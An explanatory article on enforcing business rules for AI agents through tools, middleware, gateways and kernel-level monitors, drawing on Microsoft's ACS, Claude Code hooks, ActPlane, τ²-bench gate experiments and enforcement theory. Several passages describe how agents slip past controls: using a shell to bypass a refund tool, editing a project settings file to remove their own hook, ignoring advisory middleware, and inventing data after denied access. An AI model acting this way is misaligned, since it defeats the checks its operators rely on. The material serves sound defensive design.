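A tool's refusal prevents the violation, but the agent still has to respond sensibly. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the response they call for. An agent should repeat a call after a dropped connection, correct it after a faulty argument, and stop and tell the user after a denied permission. Models often choose the wrong response. After a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

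When the error message included one sentence stating the right response, five of the six models acted correctly more often on temporary and fixable errors. Putting the advice in a separate message after the failed call worked even better for most models, but a tool's author usually can't do this because the harness controls where a tool's output appears. In a small test, a data service denied a coding agent access, and the agent invented the data in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with another. When the harness added a message saying that no retry would help, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs.

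However, advice to retry can do harm. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout does not prove an action failed, so a tool should recommend a retry only if repeating the call is safe.

Naming the valid alternatives in an error message also helps. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), two models played text adventure games while a program rejected invalid moves. With ordinary error messages, Qwen won 14 of 50 games and Llama won 8. When the messages gave the location of the error, the value found there and the valid alternatives, Qwen won 36 and Llama won 29. The alternatives accounted for most of the gain, and presenting the information in a plain sentence worked about as well as structured data. On 15 of the games, doubling the number of model calls with the ordinary messages produced no additional wins.

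The cancellation tool's suggestion to offer a return follows this advice. An error message is also text in the context, so the model may ignore it, but the order remains unchanged either way.

### The three remaining rules

The third rule requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before a refund. Neither the order number nor the order itself shows whether this has happened. Adding an "identity_verified" argument would not enforce the rule, because the model would fill it in and could enter "true" without having done the check. Like a prompt, the argument would rely on the model to follow the rule.

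The tool needs a record that the model cannot write. When the identity check succeeds, its own code can store the customer's number, the conversation and the time. The refund tool then looks for a recent entry that matches both the conversation and the owner of the order:

```python
        if not checks.passed(conversation_id, order.customer_id):
            return "Refused: verify the customer's identity, then try again."
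```

The harness has to supply the conversation number, since a model could enter one from another conversation. Code must also check the customer's identity, because if the model decides whether the customer seems genuine, the record will only contain the model's guess. For example, the code could compare a number the customer enters with one sent to their phone.

Fan and colleagues use the same technique in their coding agent. Its file tools track which files the agent has read and block edits to any others. They also store a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, so they can detect whether the file has changed since the agent read it.

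The refund tool can't enforce the fourth rule, to explain decisions courteously, because the agent writes the message to the customer. The tool can return a reason for the agent to pass on, but the agent may leave it out or phrase it rudely. Even if every message had to go through a tool, the developer would still have to write a test for courtesy.

The fifth rule, to escalate reports of fraud, is difficult to build into a tool for two reasons. First, whether the rule applies depends on what a customer's message means, which no stored field contains. Second, the agent breaks the rule by failing to call the escalation tool, and a tool's code runs only after the model calls it. The refund tool can cover part of the problem by refusing to refund orders that the shop's systems have flagged. But if a customer reports a stolen card and the agent only apologises, no tool runs that could enforce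 the rule.

### Names and descriptions

A tool's name and description reach the agent only as prompt text. According to *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), ambiguous names and overlapping tools can lead an agent to call the wrong tool or skip one it needs. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), editing only a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested three descriptions of the same tool on graph problems. Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of runs, depending on the description. The paper also found that moving the description into the system prompt made Qwen3-8B call the tool every time on a set of chemistry problems.

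A good tool description can prevent many mistakes. When Anthropic launched a web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to its searches, which distorted the results. A better description fixed this. Descriptions also take up space, so an agent with many tools can read short summaries first and load a full description only when needed. In Wang's experiments, agents that did this used about 4,000 fewer tokens and were no worse at finding the right tool.

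A tool description controls an agent no more reliably than any other instruction, so the code still has to check the rule. The developer also has to keep the description and the code consistent, because nothing forces them to match.

This is a particular concern with tools from other companies, many of which reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, and found that poor descriptions were widespread. When several servers offered the same function, a well-written description raised a server's chance of being selected by a model by up to 260%. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to write descriptions that make models more likely to choose their tools, and whatever they write goes into the agent's context.

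### Limits of rules in tools

Rules in tools tend to end up in several places. Besides the refund tool, the shop may have other tools that give money back, such as those for cancelling paid orders, exchanging items and issuing vouchers, each perhaps written by a different team. If no customer may receive more than 300 dollars a month, every one of these tools has to apply the limit and count what the others have paid. A developer who later adds another tool has to know about the rule. A shared function for the check reduces the copying, but each tool still has to call it.

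The shop also cannot edit a tool that belongs to another company. It can write its own tool around the external one, add the missing checks and give the agent only the new version. The shop then has to update this tool whenever the other company changes its service. Some protections are hard to add from outside. Wang points out that developers may have to work out themselves whether an older system can repeat an action safely, since software often cannot determine this.

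Finally, an agent can often use a general-purpose tool to bypass the limits built into a specific one. For example, a carefully designed refund tool offers little protection if the agent also has a shell with access to the payment system.

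## Checking actions in a middleware layer

The shop's monthly limit of 300 dollars per customer applies to every tool that gives money back. Middleware lets a developer write such a limit once, in code that runs before each of these tools. This also works for tools from other companies, whose code the shop cannot edit.

### One tool call from request to record

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) separates the steps of a check. Microsoft (2026) announced it on 2 June as open-source code for agents built with any framework, and it is still a preview. (An unrelated project, the Agent Control Standard, uses the same acronym.) According to Microsoft, customers had been scattering rules across prompts, application code and the hooks of particular frameworks. A company with several frameworks had to rewrite each rule for each one, and its security team had no single place to review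 the rules.

Suppose the model requests a refund for order 1182, the kettle, before anyone has verified the customer's identity. The harness, which Microsoft calls the host, intercepts the call and passes it to ACS before running the refund tool. It also sends a snapshot, a structured description of the situation that might include the customer's account, earlier tool calls and any approvals. ACS keeps no memory between checks, so it cannot use a fact that the host leaves out of the snapshot.

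ACS then selects the part of the snapshot that the rule concerns, here the tool's arguments. It adds stored facts about the tool, such as which data the tool may receive, and can add results from other programs, such as a classifier that looks for personal data. The predicate runs on all of this. Developers usually write the predicate in Rego or Cedar, two languages for access rules. A file called the manifest specifies which rule applies at which point. In Microsoft's example, a rule denies emails to recipients outside the company. A Python program and a Node program that load the same manifest get the same verdict.

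There are five possible verdicts:

- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Warn:** the action goes ahead, and the host records or displays a warning.
- **Deny:** the host blocks the action.
- **Escalate:** the host asks a person or an approval system, and blocks the action if neither is available.
- **Transform:** the host uses a changed version, for example one with a card number removed.

ACS returns a deny verdict for the kettle refund because nobody has verified the customer's identity. The host skips the refund tool and can give the model the reason instead of a result, so the model can run the identity check and try again. ACS only returns the verdict, so if a bug made the host ignore it, the shop would still pay the refund.

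Finally, ACS emits a record with the verdict, a reason code, the rule's identifier and the time taken. By default the record omits tool arguments and personal data, so the shop has to log the order number separately. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers the larger toolkit containing ACS, says the toolkit's log shows what an agent attempted and whether the check allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

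The host can call ACS at eight points. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund agent.

| Point | When the host calls ACS | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| agent_startup | Before a session starts | Confirm that the agent has only its four tools |
| input | When a message arrives | Look for a report of fraud |
| pre_model_call | Before the model receives its context | Remove card numbers |
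| post_model_call | After the model responds | Reject a response that requests two refunds at once |
| pre_tool_call | Before a tool runs | Check a refund against the rules |
| post_tool_call | After a tool returns a result | Hide another customer's address |
| output | Before the reply goes out | Hold a message that promises an unpaid refund |
| agent_shutdown | Before the session closes | Confirm that the log is complete |

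Tool-level checks don't run if the agent never calls a tool. The host therefore also calls ACS when a message arrives and before the reply goes out. To enforce the fraud rule at these points, the shop needs a predicate that recognises a report of fraud, which is a harder problem.

### The identity rule as a check over past calls

Ordinary access control checks whether an account may use a resource. Microsoft points out that this is not enough for an agent, because the same permission can be safe at one moment and risky the next. For example, an agent may be allowed to post meeting summaries to a chat channel, but posting there becomes dangerous once it has read a confidential document. A check therefore has to take the agent's earlier actions into account.

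The shop's third rule, to verify the customer's identity before a refund, is a simple case. A check for it can search the harness's record of the conversation's tool calls:

```python
PAYING_TOOLS = {"refund_order", "issue_voucher"}

def identity_first(call, history, orders):
    if call.name not in PAYING_TOOLS:
        return "allow", ""
    order = orders.get(call.args["order_id"])
    if order is None:
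        return "deny", "No order has this number."
    for past in history:
        if (past.name == "verify_identity"
                and past.result["passed"]
                and past.result["customer_id"] == order.customer_id):
            return "allow", ""
    return "deny", "Verify the customer's identity, then try again."
```

The function searches the history for a successful identity check of the person who owns the order. A customer's message saying "I already verified myself" has no effect, because the history contains only calls that the harness ran and the results it received. The history must also be the harness's full record. Some harnesses summarise old messages to save space in the context, and a summary might omit the identity check or describe it wrongly.

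At the tool level, the same rule needed a separate store that the identity tool wrote to and the refund tool read. In middleware, the harness's existing record is enough. The developer can extend the rule to another tool by adding its name to the first line, but someone has to remember to do this. A stricter version would list the tools that don't pay out money and apply the rule to all others.

Each such check also covers only the sequence its author thought of. Microsoft gives an example among the limits of its toolkit: an agent reads the customer list and then posts it to a public channel, and the policy allows both actions. An ACS rule could forbid this combination, but only if someone had written it and the host supplied the earlier calls.

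### The reference monitor

The idea behind such checks is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The main danger was a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to get at other people's data. An agent with a shell is in a similar position, even if no one intends harm, because it has legitimate access and can write programs.

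Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements it must meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the check can remove it.
2. It must always run. If some programs can skip it, security also depends on those programs, and they have to meet the same requirements.
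3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not always run, because the operating system suspended it while doing work on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. Treating the whole operating system as the check would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it too large to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

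Agent middleware comes closest to meeting the requirement that it be small. The identity check is about a dozen lines long. ACS keeps no state and returns the same verdict for the same inputs, so a tester can save snapshots and replay them after each change. But ACS relies on host code to build the snapshot and carry out the verdict, and by Anderson's argument, people would have to verify that code too.

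A middleware check can miss some tool calls, depending on the setup. Middleware in the harness runs only on calls the harness sends, and the developer has to connect it to every tool. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that MCP, the standard that connects many outside tools, has no built-in point for checking a call against a policy. In Claude Code, developers can attach checks called hooks to tool calls and limit them to certain shell commands. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes this command filter as best-effort and recommends the separate permission system for firm prohibitions.

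Protection against tampering is usually the weakest of the three. Claude Code can read hooks from a settings file in the project folder, and it normally picks up edits to that file while it runs. An agent that can edit the file might remove its own check unless another control protects the file. Administrators can avoid this by placing hooks in centrally managed settings, where user and project settings cannot switch them off. Microsoft describes its toolkit as application-layer middleware and recommends containers and network rules beneath it to restrict an agent that gets past it.

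Most middleware is therefore a partial reference monitor. It stops the ordinary mistakes of a model that uses its tools as intended, but it is less reliable against a model or attacker that looks for a way around it. Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some kinds of rules.

### When the check breaks

Checks can crash or time out. The identity check above has a bug that can make it crash. If the identity tool times out, its result may have no "passed" field, and the function stops with an error. A fail-open system then lets the refund go ahead, while a fail-closed system refuses it.

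Current products differ in what they do when a check itself fails. ACS is fail-closed and returns deny after any error. Claude Code's hooks are mostly fail-open. According to Anthropic, a tool call normally goes ahead if a hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped file path. Exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, doesn't block the call either; a script has to exit with code 2 to do that. Developers can reverse the default for a command or web hook by setting "onFailure" to "block". Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, has a similar layer where each check can have its own setting. Its guide, *Interventions*, recommends refusing the action when a security check fails and continuing when only a logger fails. By default, an error ends the whole run.

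Fail-open seems better on a rough calculation. Suppose the check is broken during 100 conversations about refunds, and the agent attempts a forbidden refund in 1 conversation out of 200, as in the earlier example. Fail-open then allows an average of 0.5 forbidden refunds, while fail-closed delays nearly 100 legitimate ones. Fail-closed is better only if a wrongful refund costs the shop at least about 200 times as much as a delayed one.

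However, this assumes that failures are unrelated to violations. The bug in the identity check appears only after an attempt to verify the customer has timed out. The customer may well still be unverified, which is when the rule matters most. An attacker who found a way to crash the check could also do so deliberately. For payments, the shop should therefore choose fail-closed and send affected customers to a colleague. If a check that only counts order lookups breaks, the shop can let the lookups continue.

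Fail-closed handling doesn't help if no rules are loaded. Microsoft's toolkit denies an action when a policy evaluation fails, but Microsoft warns that it allows every action when a developer forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode avoids the problem by requiring an explicit rule for every permitted action.

### Inside the process, at a gateway or in the operating system

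Middleware is easiest to add inside the agent's own process, the running program that contains the harness. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a loan assistant with tools for checking credit scores, looking up rates and approving small loans. Four pieces of middleware in the same process keep a log, apply a policy, restrict the agent to the first two tools and look for unusual behaviour. A check here can use all the data the harness holds, including the conversation and past calls. It is also fast, as Microsoft says evaluating a policy takes under 0.1 milliseconds. But other code in the process can call the tools directly and skip the check.

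A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. If only the gateway holds the key to the payment system, a call that bypasses the gateway cannot pay anyone. Altering the check also requires breaking into the gateway. But the gateway has less information. It receives the refund request, but has a record of the identity check only if that call also passed through it or the harness reports it. If the information comes from the harness, the gateway depends on that report being accurate.

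Network rules act on even less information. *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification*, a brief from the firewall company Aviatrix, describes software that turns an ACS policy into firewall rules. Aviatrix claims that an agent that ignores its own policy still cannot reach a forbidden tool. But a firewall that only controls destinations will treat justified and unjustified refunds alike, since both go to the same payment company.

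A tool call may launch other programs, and checking only the original request can miss what those programs do. The operating system can observe them as they run. *ActPlane* therefore places rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It tracks processes, files and network connections, including those of programs that the agent starts indirectly. For example, a rule can require that tests have passed since the last edit before the agent records a new version of the code.

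Rules of this kind need precise commands and file names, which project instructions often leave out. In 64 software projects, the researchers found 1,127 rules about observable actions or file contents. About 74% of these rules depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write concrete rules itself. The agent can add restrictions while it works, but it cannot weaken the rules loaded before it started.

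In a test on 190 recorded runs of coding agents, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three systems that checked only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. The researchers designed most of the violations to produce their effects indirectly, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in everyday use. With ActPlane, agent workloads took 1.9% longer, and a demanding software build took up to 8.4% longer.

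In the experiment, the agent was also much more likely to comply when it was told why an action was blocked. It went on to comply after 98% of detected violations when given a reason, but after only 31% when given none. The version that gave no reasons detected almost as many violations (75%).

For the shop, kernel rules could stop the agent's other programs from contacting the payment company. The rules could not distinguish a 60-dollar refund from an 80-dollar one, because both are network connections at the kernel level.

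### Is middleware weaker than the tool?

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for turning legal obligations into checks on agents, ranks four places to put a rule, from least to most robust: the prompt, orchestration code, the tool, and an external policy layer such as a gateway or network rules. Orchestration code plans the agent's calls and sends them to the tools. Middleware inside the process is part of this code, so it ranks below the tool. Besanson argues that an agent may find a path around orchestration code but cannot get around a tool that refuses a call.

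A rule should go inside the tool when several programs use that tool. If two agents and a shop's accounting software can all call the same refund tool, a rule inside the tool applies to all three, but middleware in one agent's harness applies only to that agent.

The opposite holds when several tools have the same effect. If the refund tool rejects a request, the agent can still issue a voucher for the same amount. A single middleware rule can cover both tools, provided they both belong to that agent. The ranking is based on whether the agent can get past one tool's rejection, but the shop can lose money through any of the tools.

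The tool can handle simultaneous requests better than middleware can. If the model requests two refunds for one order at once, both requests can pass a middleware check before the shop pays either. The lock inside the refund tool prevents this. Middleware could hold a lock too, but it would have to keep it until the tool finished, and the lock would still not cover other programs.

The ranking makes no difference when a tool is just a function in the same process as the harness, as many tools are. Code that can tamper with the middleware can then also tamper with the tool, so moving a rule from one to the other does not isolate it any better.

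The external layer is rightly ranked as the hardest to bypass, but it may lack the facts needed to apply a rule. A firewall cannot enforce the identity rule, however secure it is. Besanson also doesn't test this ranking directly. The paper's simulated procurement task compares SARC with later audits, output filters, workflow rules and a policy engine alone. The ranking is therefore best read as a guide to how hard a single check is to avoid when each layer runs separately. It does not show which layer will catch every route to a harmful result.

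The bottom of the ranking is more consistent with these cases. Besanson argues that a firm prohibition should never depend on the prompt alone, and none of the cases contradicts that. The shop could keep the refund amount and the lock in the tool, put the identity rule and the monthly limit in middleware, and store the payment key where the agent cannot read it.

### Checks by another model

Some middleware uses a second language model to decide whether to allow an action. Claude Code has "prompt" hooks, which send one question to a Claude model, and experimental "agent" hooks, which start another agent that can read files before it decides. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* suggests both for decisions that need judgment rather than fixed rules.

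Besanson calls a check that requires another model call "structurally suspect". It can double the time per step, and it is subject to the same randomness it is supposed to limit. In the *ActPlane* experiment, a language model that judged each tool call led to the right outcome in 48% of runs, about as often as fixed patterns did (45%). The model-based check's results also changed more when the researchers repeated the test with a different model. Agreement between the two tests was 0.59 for the model-based check and 0.92 for the fixed patterns, where 1 means perfect agreement.

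A check by a second model is still enforcement in one sense, because the harness blocks a rejected call even if the agent repeats it. But the model's judgment may come out differently next time, and text from a customer or a web page may influence it, so the shop has to measure its reliability as it would a prompt's. The second model still gives the shop another chance to catch a mistake, especially if it sees less of the attacker's text than the agent does.

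There may be no better option for the fraud rule, since no stored field records what a customer means. ACS offers a reasonable setup in which a model reads the message and adds its assessment to the facts, and a fixed rule then decides. The rule could send every message marked as possible fraud to a colleague, and the model's assessment would never override another check's refusal. The model could then cause unnecessary escalations or miss a report, but it could not approve a forbidden refund.

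### Middleware that only gives advice

Middleware can also change what the model reads. *The Middleware Gap in AI Agent Frameworks* (Rao, 2026) gives code for a layer that counts tool results. After five, the layer adds a notice to the system message that the model should prefer working with what it has. The model can still request a sixth call, which runs as usual.

An instruction that middleware inserts into the context still works at the prompt level, because it doesn't change how calls are executed. It may work better than a standing instruction, since it appears only when relevant. But it cannot guarantee a limit of five calls, for which the developer would have to have the middleware refuse the sixth call.

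The names of verdicts don't always make this distinction clear. In Strands Agents, a "guide" verdict before a tool call cancels the call and sends the model feedback on what to change, though the name suggests only advice. ActPlane's "notify" rules let the action proceed and only send the agent a message. About two-thirds of the rule clauses in its study of software projects were of this kind. A developer can classify any such measure by asking what happens if the model ignores the message.

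### Four checks on an airline agent

The best direct evidence on middleware comes from Reddy and colleagues, who added four fixed checks, called gates, to the airline agent of τ²-bench. The airline's tools largely do not enforce its policy, so they can carry out calls that break it. Before a tool changed the database, each gate read the proposed call and the current state, then either allowed the call or returned a reason for refusing it. The gates did not use the answer key or another model, and if a gate malfunctioned, it let the call through.

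The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, and gpt-4.1 played the customer. Over five runs of each of the 50 tasks, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, the gain was almost the same, at 12.3 points (4.1 to 21.3). The agent also became more consistent. In the original runs, the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

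Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked an action. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, accounting for 25 of the 31 additional successful runs. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

The researchers also compared each refusal with the task's reference solution and counted the refusal as correct if that solution also avoided the blocked change.

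| What the gate blocked | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that does not qualify | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Mispricing free bags or wrongly removing bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. They tested a version with five gates by removing one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. The 2-point drop is far smaller than the total gain of about 12 points, so this test alone is weak support for their claim. The gate's 161 correct refusals are stronger evidence.

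The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the reference solution makes, and because the check is fixed, it would block them again in every rerun. The gate that requires the agent to read a record first searches the history of calls, much like the shop's identity check. Its 20 false blocks suggest that it is easy to make rules about the order of steps too strict.

The gates were especially useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents on gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 solved it in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The cancellation gate used the booking record, so the customer's lies had no effect. But a refusal does not ensure that the agent finds a permitted solution. On another task, gpt-4o-mini kept triggering the refusal and failed all five runs.

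The gates also helped a stronger model, gpt-5.2, raising its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the researchers did not repeat this test. In 43 of the 250 runs, the model still attempted changes that the gates blocked. Its results got worse on three tasks where gates refused calls, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the gates for gpt-4o-mini.

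In the benchmark's shop, the tools already reject many forbidden calls, which left the middleware little to prevent. On eight shop tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted. On a general test of tool use, a simple gate refused nothing in 200 tasks. The gain was 30 points on eight airline tasks chosen because they often led to violations. The benefit of middleware therefore depends heavily on what the tools already enforce and how often the agent attempts something forbidden.

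The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so they do not know how well the gates would work on new ones. They did not separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining the refusal, which made a large difference in the ActPlane experiment. They also did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, which might have achieved part of the gain without new code.

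## Which rules each level can enforce

The right level for a rule depends mainly on the information needed to check it. The airline's cancellation gate could check each case using the booking record alone, but other rules depend on what the agent did earlier, what the customer said, or a judgement that no record can settle.

### What a rule depends on

A schema can enforce rules that depend only on the call's arguments, such as a limit of 500 dollars per refund or five passengers per booking. Other rules also depend on stored state, such as the price of an order or whether it has shipped. Code can check these rules exactly if it can read the database and the records are correct.

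Rules about history depend on the agent's earlier actions. Under the shop's identity rule, for example, a refund call is allowed only after a successful identity check.

Some rules depend on the dialogue. The airline in τ²-bench requires its agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The transcript contains the customer's answer, but that answer might be "go ahead, as long as it's the morning flight", so a check has to interpret it before applying the rule.

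Rules about courtesy and suspected fraud require judging quality or intent. Two careful people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether a reply was courteous, so even a check with all the information could reach a result that some people would consider wrong.

Duties to act, such as escalating fraud, can depend on any of these facts. As with the refund tool, a check that can only refuse calls cannot enforce these duties when the agent leaves something out, because there is no call to refuse.

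*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the airline's policy into 43 rules, of which 14 depend only on a call's arguments and 29 require the dialogue or the result of an earlier lookup. Going by their list, 10 of the 29 need only a lookup, such as whether a booking is in basic economy, and 19 depend at least partly on the dialogue. A tool or middleware that can read the database could therefore decide 24 of the 43 rules without reading the conversation.

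Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the list treats a ban on compensation "for any other reason" as a rule about arguments, but checking it requires knowing the reason. Reclassifying a few rules would not change the overall pattern for this airline, though another company's policy could have a very different mix of rules.

### The five refund rules

The shop's rules cover most of these cases.

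| Rule | What decides it | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Never refund more than the customer paid | The amount and the stored price | Tool |
| 2. One refund per order | The stored refund status | Tool |
| 3. Verify identity first | The history of calls | Middleware, or a tool with its own record |
| 4. Explain decisions courteously | A judgement of quality, and a duty to explain | Prompt |
| 5. Escalate reports of fraud | The meaning of a message, and a duty to act | Prompt, plus middleware that reads messages |

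The first two rules belong in the refund tool, which has the price and the refund status when it pays. The identity rule fits better in middleware, where one check covers both refunds and vouchers.

The last two rules are easier to handle in parts. "Explain decisions courteously" requires the agent to give an explanation and to word it politely. Code can supply the explanation by adding the reason returned by the refund tool to any reply that follows a refusal, so only the politeness depends on the prompt. For the fraud rule, a model has to read the message, but code can carry out the handover every time.

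The prompt should still include all five rules. If it omits the identity rule, the agent will request refunds too early, have them refused and perhaps promise customers money that the tool won't pay out.

### Rules about the agent's path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function with four inputs:

f(A, P, a, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1.

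A is the agent, including details such as its owner and registered purpose. P is its path so far, which consists of the steps it has completed and their results. The proposed action is a, and Σ is the state of the organisation, which includes facts that no single agent's path contains. The output is the probability that the action would break the policy, which is 0 or 1 for most rules. This function splits the state s, used in the test g(a, s) at the start, into the agent's own past and the facts it shares with others.

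Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action, so it can determine whether this agent may send email at all. A prompt only changes which actions the model is likely to propose and doesn't compute the function.

Rules about the sequence of an agent's steps need to be checked while the agent runs. For example, a company might let an agent read customer records and send email, but forbid it to email confidential data to outsiders. Nobody can know in advance what the agent will have read before it sends an email, because the model chooses the steps as it goes. With access control alone, the developer can either remove the email tool, which also blocks harmless reports, or keep it and risk leaking confidential data. A later review of the log could find a violation, but only after the email had been sent.

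Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values and updating them after every step, so that such a check doesn't have to reread the whole path. Examples are the highest confidentiality level so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. For the shop's identity rule, the verified customer's number is enough.

Rules that depend only on A need no check during the run. For example, before a task starts, software can confirm that nobody has altered the agent's prompt or tools since the agent was registered. Kaptein and colleagues also include limits on operating hours in this group, although a task that starts just before closing time could run past it.

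The organisational state matters when several agents work for the same company. A bank, for example, may have to keep its advisory and trading sides apart. If an advisory agent has read about a pending deal and delegates a task to a trading agent, neither agent's own path shows a violation, but the combination may be one. In the simpler case of the shop, if two agents can both issue refunds, enforcing the monthly limit of 300 dollars per customer requires a total of both agents' refunds. Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework but did not test it in an experiment.

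Some rules depend less on the order of events than on which events influenced others. For example, whether an email is harmful may depend on whether its text came from a public document or a confidential one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of events in which an arrow means that one event may have influenced another. Labels spread along the arrows, so an event that depends on a sensitive event is also labeled sensitive. In the paper's example, an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction, then reads an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside. The rule blocks any outgoing message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

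The graph can only record possible influence, because nobody can observe which parts of the context the model used. The same rule would therefore also block a harmless email that the agent wrote after reading both documents.

### Safety properties

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. A rule is a safety property if every violation can be identified from a finite sequence of steps and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. The term does not refer to how dangerous a violation is.

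One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it allows everything except sending. For the shop's identity rule, the monitor starts in "not verified", where it refuses refunds, and a successful identity check moves it to "verified", where it allows them.

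A monitor can enforce only safety properties because it observes a single run, and only up to the present. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that compares different possible runs. A ban on revealing a secret is such a rule, because whether a message reveals the secret depends on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been different. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. The event graph's ban on messages that may depend on sensitive data is an example.

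The monitor also has no information about future actions, so it cannot enforce a rule that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver, so the monitor can never establish a violation and halt. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but the seller may then do nothing.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "No customer waits more than two minutes" is a safety property, because any violation can be identified after a finite time. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation, because it cannot stop time from passing. It could instead enforce a limit of ten tool calls before the agent replies, because it can refuse the eleventh call.

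A developer can always replace a rule with a stricter one, since a monitor that enforces the stricter rule also enforces the original. However, the stricter monitor may block actions that the original rule allows. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every action enforces every safety property. Several monitors used together enforce all of their rules, so the shop doesn't need to put all its checks in one place.

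### Bringing about an action

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of its own. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because the confirmation might still come at any later point. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding back the payment until the program issues the confirmation and then releasing both, so a payment never goes out if its confirmation never comes.

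This works only while the monitor can still hold the payment back. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a gate in front of an agent's tools that must decide on each call before it runs. The gate should never let a violation through and never interfere with a run that complies. No gate can do both for this rule, because allowing the payment releases the money before a confirmation that may never follow, while blocking it may interfere with a run that was about to confirm. Letting the gate replace one call with another does not help. Ray proves that such gates can enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata.

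The shop can recover some of the lost enforcement power through tool design. If the refund tool queues each payment and reports the refund as scheduled, the agent can continue the conversation, and code can release the money after the confirmation. The queue then serves the same purpose as the edit automaton's suppression.

To enforce the duty to escalate fraud, the shop needs insertion, where the harness itself calls the handover tool once a model has marked a message as possible fraud. The handover then no longer depends on the agent, though it still depends on the model that marks the messages. The shop could instead turn the duty into a prohibition, with middleware refusing every other tool call and every reply until the agent hands over the conversation. This works less well because the agent may keep trying other actions while the customer waits.

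Code can insert an action only if it can specify the action fully. For example, it can insert a handover, which needs only the conversation number. Helping a customer repair a phone connection requires a series of decisions, so the model has to do this, and the developer has to describe it in the prompt.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes this approach in CUGA, an IBM agent. When a user's request matches a stored topic, the harness adds a "playbook" of steps to the system prompt. For "find primary care doctors near me", the steps are to look up the user's insurance, find the internal code for primary care and then search every page of results. The playbook is only prompt text, so the model can skip a step, although Shlomov and colleagues say that the playbook enforces the sequence.

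### What changes for agents

The older theory assumes that a monitor can tell whether an action is forbidden. Ray identifies four complications for agents: the predicates may be fallible, the effects are often irreversible, the calls contain unbounded data, and untrusted content can influence what the agent proposes.

An assistant that sends emails and transfers money might have three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap. It must send nothing more after the user withdraws access. Given reliable records, code can enforce the cap and the withdrawal exactly. The email rule depends on whether a text contains personal data, which a model has to judge.

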